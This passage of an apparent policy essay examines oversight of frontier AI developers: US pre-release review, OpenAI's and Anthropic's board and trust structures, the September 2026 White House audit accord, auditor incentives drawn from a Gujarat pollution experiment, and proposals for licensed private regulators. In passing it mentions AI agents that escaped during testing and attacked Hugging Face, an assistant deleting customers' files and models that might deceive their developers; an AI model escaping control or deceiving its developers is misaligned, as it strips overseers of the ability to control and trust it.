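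Two weeks after the withdrawal, the government pressured OpenAI into restricting the initial release of GPT-5.6. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would first offer the model only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. A wider release followed. OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products, so it had good reason not to treat the government's request as optional.

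The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to make it public. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Just Security expects courts to block any attempt to require permits without a law authorizing them. Both could be right, because a developer might eventually win in court but would lose sales while it waited, so asking for permission could be cheaper.

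Secrecy makes the system hard to judge. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico it was "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff. The James Madison Institute worries that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool. Outsiders can't dismiss that concern, because the administration running the system had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. No public evidence connects the two actions, but without published criteria outsiders can't check whether officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

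A US developer can no longer count on releasing the most capable models whenever its executives are satisfied. The developer still decides what to build, which tests to run and when to propose a launch. It can also hold a model back for longer than the government asks. For less advanced models, and for harms unrelated to national security, release remains almost entirely the company's choice. For example, the export control office probably wouldn't intervene over an assistant that deletes customers' files.

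A review before release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. It would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during testing. Executives who use an unreleased model to speed up their own research are still constrained mainly by their own policies.

If the government reviews a model before release, the chief executive can tell investors that the company had no choice about the delay, and the company will lose less business if competitors have to wait as well. This should make it easier for a developer to be careful. The drawback is that after an accident, the company can say that the government examined the model and allowed its release.

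## What corporate governance studies and boardroom conflicts show

Chief executives make most release decisions, but their boards can replace them. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that directors chosen by investors would put safety ahead of profit, so both companies gave people with a duty to the mission the power to choose directors. OpenAI's arrangement faced a serious test in November 2023, and Anthropic's is under new pressure now that the public can buy its shares.

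### Three ways to protect a mission

A nonprofit can control a company. The nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both.

A company can also register as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware courts rarely second-guess how directors strike this balance, provided they took care and had no conflict of interest. Directors therefore have little reason to fear a lawsuit whether they put safety or profit first.

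Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors through a special class of stock called Class T. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

| Design | Who can enforce the mission in court | Who can change the rules |
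|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general | The nonprofit's board, under the attorney general's supervision |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders who own 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed | The board and a majority of shareholder votes, unless the charter requires more |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic itself, and large shareholders who have held their shares for long enough | The trustees together with large majorities of several classes of shareholder |

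Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* also describes a failsafe, under which large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

The hospital in the earlier example could not use any of these routes to court. Shareholders are an especially odd choice of enforcers for the trust. *Amoral Drift* points out that they might sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably won't sue lax trustees who allow unsafe and profitable strategies.

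### Four days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board could legally do this without asking Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, or any other investor.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Microsoft promised them all jobs, so they would have risked little by leaving. They also could lose money if the company fell apart. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion in the previous sale, but after the dismissal some began to pull out and considered revaluing the shares at zero.

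OpenAI also ran on Microsoft's servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that its work would be paralysed if Microsoft cut it off.

Four days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it could not make employees work for someone else or replace Microsoft's computing power in a week.

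The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about AI safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who voted for the dismissal, later said in a deposition that he had written other directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. The board gave staff very little explanation at the time. Directors who could show employees that a model was dangerous might have kept more of their support.

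### Pressure from staff and suppliers

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who asked why public companies abandon social commitments that many of their shareholders support. Suppose an investor owns $10,000 of shares in a careful company, and a bidder who plans to cut safety offers her $11,000 for them. She would give up $5,000 to stop the takeover. But if her decision has a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the outcome, refusing to sell is worth 50 cents to her and costs her $1,000, so she sells. Directors who foresee this may cut safety themselves to avoid becoming a takeover target.

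OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against this by taking power away from shareholders. *Amoral Drift* argues that the main danger comes instead from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of the company's future profits and whom the company can't easily replace. They have more leverage than ordinary shareholders, who can sell their shares if they are unhappy, because a research team can leave and a cloud provider can stop supplying computing power.

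The theory fits what happened in 2023, but the chapter's account of the causes is admittedly speculative. Loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision would have produced the same letter. Employees with shares don't always favor speed either. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July 2026 letter asking for the option to slow down.

Companies could try to change what superstakeholders want, for example by giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and a study cited in *Amoral Drift* found that executives with environmental and social targets in their pay plans nearly always meet them. Employees also typically receive such shares after about three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear.

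Another option is a low-interest loan that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, so they would lose money by pushing for the change. This would make the commitment to the mission credible if an AI developer could find enough lenders willing to accept a low return.

### What two attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. An ordinary company could have made a similar change with the approval of its board and shareholders. Because OpenAI was a charity, it also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of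 Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Outsiders could only petition these officials. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations did so in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions". By then OpenAI had already agreed, under pressure from both attorneys general, to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring that October and turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware announcement set these main conditions:

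- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee that can halt a release belongs to the foundation. Its chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least one other foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
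- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

On paper, the rule about safety is stricter than Anthropic's legal duty to balance its mission against shareholders' interests. The last condition is weaker than it looks, because the agreement lets the foundation's board decide to give up control without California's permission. The foundation only has to give notice, and California would then have three weeks to object or go to court.

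Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors did try to impose their will in 2023, but lost. Many directors now sit on both boards. The foundation also owns 26% of the company, so it grows richer as profits rise. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

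The foundation added a more independent voice in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He observes the company's board meetings but cannot vote at them.

Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, according to Fortune (2025), so a threat to cut off the servers would be less frightening than in 2023. But OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Investors, whose returns OpenAI had previously capped at up to 100 times their investment, received ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

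The courts have not decided whether OpenAI betrayed its original mission. Elon Musk, who had given it $38 million in its early years and now runs a competitor, sued over its turn toward profit. In a November 2017 journal entry used as evidence, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recognised that the company could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The ruling therefore did not settle whether the founders' promises had created a charitable trust.

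OpenAI's nonprofit form led the company to give up its original plan to remove the nonprofit from control. But it had this effect mainly because it gave two public officials a say in the outcome, which is closer to co-regulation than to self-regulation.

### Anthropic after its share offering

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Its rules create five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The offering changed who fills the board's seven seats.

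| Who chooses the director | Seats before the offering | Seats after the offering |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | 4 | 4, with a possible employee vote on one |
| Holders of common shares | 2 | 3, controlled by the founders |
| Investors with preferred shares | 1 | 0 |

The trust was not using its full power before the offering. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and it had not replaced him by October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post on the company's charter. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break most ties. The seat was still empty in late October, when 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) described the new structure.

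The founders gained the most from the offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the seven founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If most of the founders agree, other shareholders can't outvote them. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes.

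One of the trust's four directors is "designated." If the trust appoints a designated director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Without that seat, the trust and the founders have three directors each. Mowshowitz therefore concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

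At OpenAI, employees overruled the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote on who holds the balance of power. That vote will make amoral drift easier if they care most about the value of their shares, but employees who joined because of Anthropic's safety record could use it to keep out a director who cared less about safety than they do.

The trust's influence also depends on whom it appoints. Mowshowitz expects it to take control once enough founders leave, but thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. Its chair has a background in global health, and the other trustees are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Most of the directors it has chosen come from the top of large companies. One of them, Vas Narasimhan, runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the approval of more than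 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. He is not an AI specialist, but that experience is useful for judging whether a risky product is ready.

Going public also makes it easier to sue over the mission. At the $380 billion valuation of early 2026, a group of shareholders would have needed $7.6 billion of shares to reach the 2% threshold, but in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. Shareholders who care about safety could pool their money and bring a case, though courts tend to defer to directors.

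Anthropic will still face financial pressure even though its trustees own no shares. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, which is six times its cash and roughly ten times its annualized revenue in November. Even directors who wanted to slow down would need a way to pay for the slowdown.

If OpenAI sells shares to the public, the new shareholders will not automatically be able to vote on its directors. Under the California agreement, the company generally needs the foundation's written approval to create shares with that right. But employees and investors would then have a daily share price to worry about.

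### Companies that foundations own

Nonprofit control is new among AI developers but common in Denmark, where foundations control Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied 113 foundation-controlled Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies performed better financially when the foundation kept more distance from management, for example by having different people on the two boards. Hansmann and Thomsen think distance helps foundation directors behave like "virtual owners", who judge the business from outside instead of defending its managers. Thomsen and other colleagues found in 2018 that Danish foundation-owned companies also survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than comparable companies.

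These studies answer the objection that a company can't compete without profit-seeking owners, but they don't show that foundations will sacrifice profit for a mission. Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, and the directors they call virtual owners did well partly because they paid attention to profit. A foundation-owned brewery also rarely has to choose between the foundation's charitable purpose and releasing its next product. Founders may have given foundations their most stable companies, which would explain some of the difference in survival.

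The finding about distance is still relevant to OpenAI, where many directors sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. Ending this overlap would make it easier for the foundation to judge the company's managers, but foundation directors with no role in the business might misjudge its staff, as *Amoral Drift* suggests happened in 2023.

### What benefit corporations have to prove

Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the purpose statements of the most economically significant public benefit corporations and found most of them too vague to have much legal force. Anthropic's purpose statement has the same problem. A director could argue in good faith that "responsible" development requires delaying a model, or releasing it before a less careful rival releases its own.

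Lawsuits have done little to clarify such duties. *Amoral Drift* finds very little public litigation over companies' purposes, and notes that directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom to consider other people's interests. The legal form therefore puts little pressure on directors to be careful, though it protects those who want to be.

Public duties don't seem to deter investors from funding a company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its public duties, but by Mowshowitz's count the company had raised $141 billion before the offering. An earlier study by Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Solomon found that ordinary venture capitalists were willing to fund benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019. Investors may accept a public mission, or they may not expect it to cost them much.

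### Directors' duty to watch for danger

Delaware law requires company directors to monitor serious risks. Under the 1996 Caremark decision, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they have one and ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) traces this line of cases up to a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, which extended the duty to senior managers.

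An AI developer's directors would risk a lawsuit if they never asked about dangerous capabilities. But courts judge the process, not the quality of the decision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the inquiry "procedural rather than technological". Directors who read the test results, discuss them and approve a dangerous release would probably be safe from this kind of lawsuit.

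The duty also protects the company more than the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so the money from the Boeing settlement went to Boeing. Courts are most willing to act when directors ignored signs that the company was breaking the law. Under California's SB 53, an AI developer breaks the law if it violates its own safety framework, so its directors would find it harder to defend ignoring a warning about such a violation than a warning about an unwise but legal release.

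### Guardians who answer to nobody

*Amoral Drift* raises the concern that the people protecting the mission are too weak, while Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, worry that they are too powerful. Both OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter find only one precedent for this arrangement, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept authority over its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000.

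In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. In response, several American states sold or restricted investments in Unilever, and in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling ice cream in the territory. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

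Unilever's managers could work around Ben & Jerry's board because they controlled the business itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI share this weakness. Trustees who elect directors, or a committee that can halt a release, have a stronger position than that board did, as long as they learn what the company is doing and employees carry out their decisions. A single case can't show how often such arrangements fail, and an AI developer's trustees might reasonably accept large losses for investors to prevent a catastrophe.

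Founder control avoids some of these problems because the person defending the mission also runs the company. After Anthropic's offering, a bidder can't exploit small shareholders in the way Hart and Zingales's theory describes, because the founders can vote down a sale. Like Zuckerberg at Meta, Amodei and his co-founders could delay a dangerous model without fear that other shareholders would replace them. The trust is meant to restrain the founders if they choose to release such a model instead. But it can outvote them only if it fills its empty seat and, in a dispute over the designated director, wins the support of employees who own shares.

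## Outside auditors and industry bodies as a supplement to market pressure

Directors depend on management for most of what they know about a model, and an outside auditor would give them a second source. In September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would each hire one. Other proposals would make outside checks a legal condition of selling advanced AI.

### The accord of September 29

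Trump signed the White House accord with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. It fills two pages, one of them signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

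1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
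4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Including training is an improvement on a government review before release. The phrase "as intended" is the weak point, because the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a filter to catch half of all requests for help with cyberattacks, and the filter catches half, the control passes. Certification of chemical companies had the same flaw. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

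The accord contained no dates, but the White House published some on December 3, after its AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
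| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check are due. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Is a moral obligation enough?

The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies will police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. This market argument is plausible for a disaster that would ruin the whole industry, but much less so for the hospital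 break-in.

Other supporters made more modest claims. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered.

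Critics doubted that companies would restrain themselves. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. The accord also does nothing to limit how fast the companies develop AI, as Gan's model of the race assumes.

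The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. In the economic models, companies offer restraint because they face the threat of a law. But on the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on legislation "elusive". The signatories had little reason to fear that Congress would act soon if they did the minimum.

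California's SB 53 could unintentionally give the accord some legal force. If a company included its new audits in the safety framework it publishes under that law, skipping one would be illegal. That also gives companies a reason to leave the audits out of their frameworks.

The internal layers address a problem that has already occurred. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. A safety team that reported directly to independent directors could have taken those concerns to them, although the directors would still have had to act.

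### Why a client gets a lenient auditor

Under the accord, each company is to "partner with" an auditor. The accord doesn't assign anyone else to choose or pay the auditor, so the developer will presumably do both. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor could review controls it had helped design.

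A hypothetical example shows how an auditor's fees can tempt it to lie. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $5 million a year and the auditor expects to keep the contract for four more years. Ignoring discounting, the contract is worth $20 million. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, its expected cost to the auditor is $10 million. A false clean report would cost the auditor $50 million in lost business and lawsuits if discovered. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $2.5 million, so an auditor that considered only money would issue the false report.

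There are two ways to give an auditor more reason to be honest. One is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. A harsh report would then no longer lose the auditor a client, so even a 5% chance of being caught lying would make honesty the better choice. The other is to have someone recheck the auditor's work. Rechecking a fifth of all audits would raise the expected cost of lying to $10 million, but that only equals the cost of honesty, so it would be safer to do both.

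Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of audit quality. Her firm would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but the proposals are sensible. Independent reviews would make poor audits more likely to be discovered, though none of the four proposals would change who hires the auditor.

### The experiment in Gujarat

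The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform of this kind in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

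Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to divide 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system for the two years of the experiment. In the other, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
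- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as we would expect if auditors were choosing numbers to satisfy the regulator.

Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they were more honest in the reformed one. This is strong evidence that the terms of employment, rather than a shortage of honest auditors in Gujarat, caused the false reports.

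The reform reduced pollution as well as false reporting. Factories in the reformed group cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mostly because the worst polluters improved. The worst polluters had the most to lose from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the experiment doesn't show what random assignment would have achieved alone. It also doesn't show that honest audits reduce harm where no regulator reads them.

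### How the accord compares

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's reformed system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | Not specified, presumably the developer |
| Who rechecks the work | Nobody routinely | Independent engineers | Nobody specified |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | No |
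| Who receives the report | The regulator | The regulator | The developer's board committee |
| Penalty for a bad result | Up to closure | Up to closure | None stated |

The accord has none of the four features that Duflo and colleagues added. In the last two rows, it is weaker than even the old system, because the auditor reports to the company's own directors and no penalty follows.

The comparison is a little unfair to the accord, because AI auditors will work under far more public attention than a small engineering consultancy in Gujarat, and a well-known firm has more reputation to lose. But reputation didn't stop Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, from approving Enron's misleading accounts before both companies collapsed.

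Copying the reform would also be harder in AI. An engineer can repeat a chimney measurement and expect a similar number, but two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors to choose from. If only three firms can do the work, each will audit the same few clients repeatedly and may still hesitate to offend them.

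A smaller change would give the board committee the power to hire and dismiss the auditor. Since 2002, American listed companies have had to give that job to a committee of independent directors, and a public body inspects the accounting firms. The accord calls for the committee to oversee the auditors and receive their reports, but doesn't let it hire them. The six companies could give the committee this power without waiting for Congress, and could also pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors.

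In Gujarat, the audits depended mostly on the law, which required them and punished the worst results. Competition between auditors for clients had been making the reports less accurate. The accord relies little on either the law or the market. Audit findings go to directors, and the company doesn't have to show them to customers, who could otherwise use them to identify careful developers.

### Private regulators with a public licence

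Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark want to use competition among the overseers themselves. Hadfield is a legal scholar and Clark a co-founder of Anthropic, so one of them has a stake in how governments regulate AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose a system with three levels:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve them.
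2. The private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, write detailed rules, inspect developers and enforce the rules.
3. Every AI developer must buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators, but may choose which.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't write technical rules quickly enough or pay enough to attract the experts they need. Private regulators could do both, and would compete to find cheaper and better ways of detecting danger. A developer would still need a regulator, but could switch if its regulator's methods were slow or clumsy.

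A developer could also leave a regulator that was too strict. With six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent a race to the bottom by checking results and withdrawing licences. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American law gave official weight to ratings from recognised agencies, but the banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies. Many securities with the highest rating turned out to be nearly worthless.

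In this system, the law would create demand for oversight, which the market would supply. The market would reward strict oversight only to the extent that the government could recognise it.

### Payments that backfire

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han show why private regulators may not become stricter when a government pays them for each violation they catch. In their model, companies choose whether to act safely, regulators choose how much effort to put into detection, and both gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. Companies can learn how thorough a regulator is and adjust their behaviour to it.

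A simplified version with invented figures shows the problem. A thorough regulator spends 20 on inspections and catches 80% of unsafe conduct, while a careless one spends nothing and catches 20%. Companies behave safely only under the thorough regulator. The table gives each regulator's expected profit per company.

| How the government pays | Thorough regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
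| 100 for each violation caught | −20 | 20 |
| 100 unless the regulator missed a violation | 80 | 20 |

The first scheme pays regulators a bounty for catching violations, which teaches them to be careless. A thorough regulator deters its companies from misbehaving, so it has nothing to catch and earns nothing to cover its expenses, while a careless one encourages many violations and occasionally gets paid for catching one.

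Bova and colleagues recommend the second scheme, which they call "vigilant incentives". The government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed something it should have found. This rewards regulators for keeping companies safe, which is what the government wants, although it can look wasteful because the government pays most when regulators report no violations.

The table's figures apply only if the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a fraction *f*, the careless regulator earns 100 − 80*f*, and a thorough one earns more only when *f* is above 25%. Below that, the safer scheme fails as well. When a regulator misses a fault such as an assistant that deletes files, customers will usually report it. When the missed fault leads to a rare catastrophe, the government may learn of it only from the disaster, so it would have to recheck some of the tests,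 as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Thomas, who has proposed an industry body for AI, sees the need for rechecking as a defect of regulatory markets, because the government would have to build its own tests and duplicate the private regulators' work. The figures above suggest that random checks can be enough, which partly answers his objection. He prefers process requirements, such as which tests a developer must run, because they are easier to verify. They are, but certified chemical plants met process requirements without any clear fall in pollution.

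Some proposals use liability law to create demand for private oversight. Under the "private governance" model that Thomas describes, a company that joins a government-certified body gets protection from some lawsuits. If one member's safety lapse causes the body to lose its certification, all its members can lose the protection, so each has a reason to watch the others. Nuclear operators felt a similar shared fate after Three Mile Island, but here the law would create it. A related California bill, SB 813, would license "independent verification organizations" whose approval brings legal benefits. Joining would be voluntary in both cases, so a developer that didn't fear lawsuits could stay out. The legal protection might also deprive a victim like the hospital of part of a claim that was already hard to prove.

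### A brokers' regulator for AI

Thomas proposes a body that developers would have to join. It would be modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, which governs more than 3,000 firms and has a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees.

Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join the body. Size could be measured by computing power, revenue or research spending. The Frontier Model Forum would serve as this body, since every leading American developer except xAI already belonged to it when Thomas wrote in April 2026. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

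The forum would write the rules, which could set minimum testing periods before release, require outside audits, or make companies spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. A major rule would need public comment and the agency's approval, with a legal deadline of months. A minor change, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, and the agency could suspend it afterwards. FINRA already works this way, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has 60 days to reverse a minor change. The fast track suits a technology that changes every few months, but it would also let companies loosen a test quickly. Congress could prevent this by reserving the fast track for changes that make a rule stricter.

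In Thomas's example of enforcement, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk must complete a further set of tests before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the forum can suspend the model and impose a fine, and in an extreme case could bar the company from operating. If the forum fails to act, the agency could go to court itself.

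This arrangement relies mainly on the law, which works partly by changing what the market rewards. A company that lost permission to sell would lose its revenue, and a careful developer would no longer lose customers to a member that skipped the required tests. A developer that did more than the rules require could still lose customers, so the forum's minimum might become the industry standard.

The body would also have less power over some models and developers than FINRA has over brokers, whom it can stop from trading at short notice. No one can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, and a suspension would have little effect on a Chinese developer with no American business.

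### Capture, competition law and scarce experts

A body that developers help to run might serve their interests. Thomas acknowledges this risk but argues that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a public rule-making process would at least be visible. He adds that a supervisor could watch a dozen members much more closely than the commission can watch thousands of brokers. After Bernard Madoff's fraud went unnoticed among those brokers, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers.

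The small membership also makes capture easier. If twelve companies each had a seat, the board would need thirteen independent directors to outvote them. Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry. An AI body would need at least the same rule, because the older industry bodies often protected their largest members. Thomas mentions only balancing industry and independent directors.

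Competition law is a stronger argument for Thomas's proposal. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Mascellino. Rivals can usually discuss good practice, but they would need more than the accord to make it legal to agree to delay their products. Congress could make such agreements legal. FINRA's legal status already protects competing brokers who agree on standards, and Thomas wants the same protection for AI developers. The supervising agency would then have to make sure that an agreement described as a safety measure wasn't a way to keep prices high.

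Expertise may be the hardest problem to solve, because every proposal relies on the same small group of people. Desai points out that an auditor needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence. One group can't automatically do the other's job. She cites a new service that combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Neither the service nor the accord increases the number of people who can evaluate the most advanced models.

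Thomas's body could use industry fees to pay market wages, which a government agency usually can't. It could also borrow safety researchers from the developers to help write audit rules. They would bring knowledge nobody else has, but would expect to return to the companies affected by their rules. Boeing's employees were in a similar position when they approved aircraft on the government's behalf. The supervising agency would need enough experts of its own to notice when borrowed staff had written a rule that was too easy to meet.
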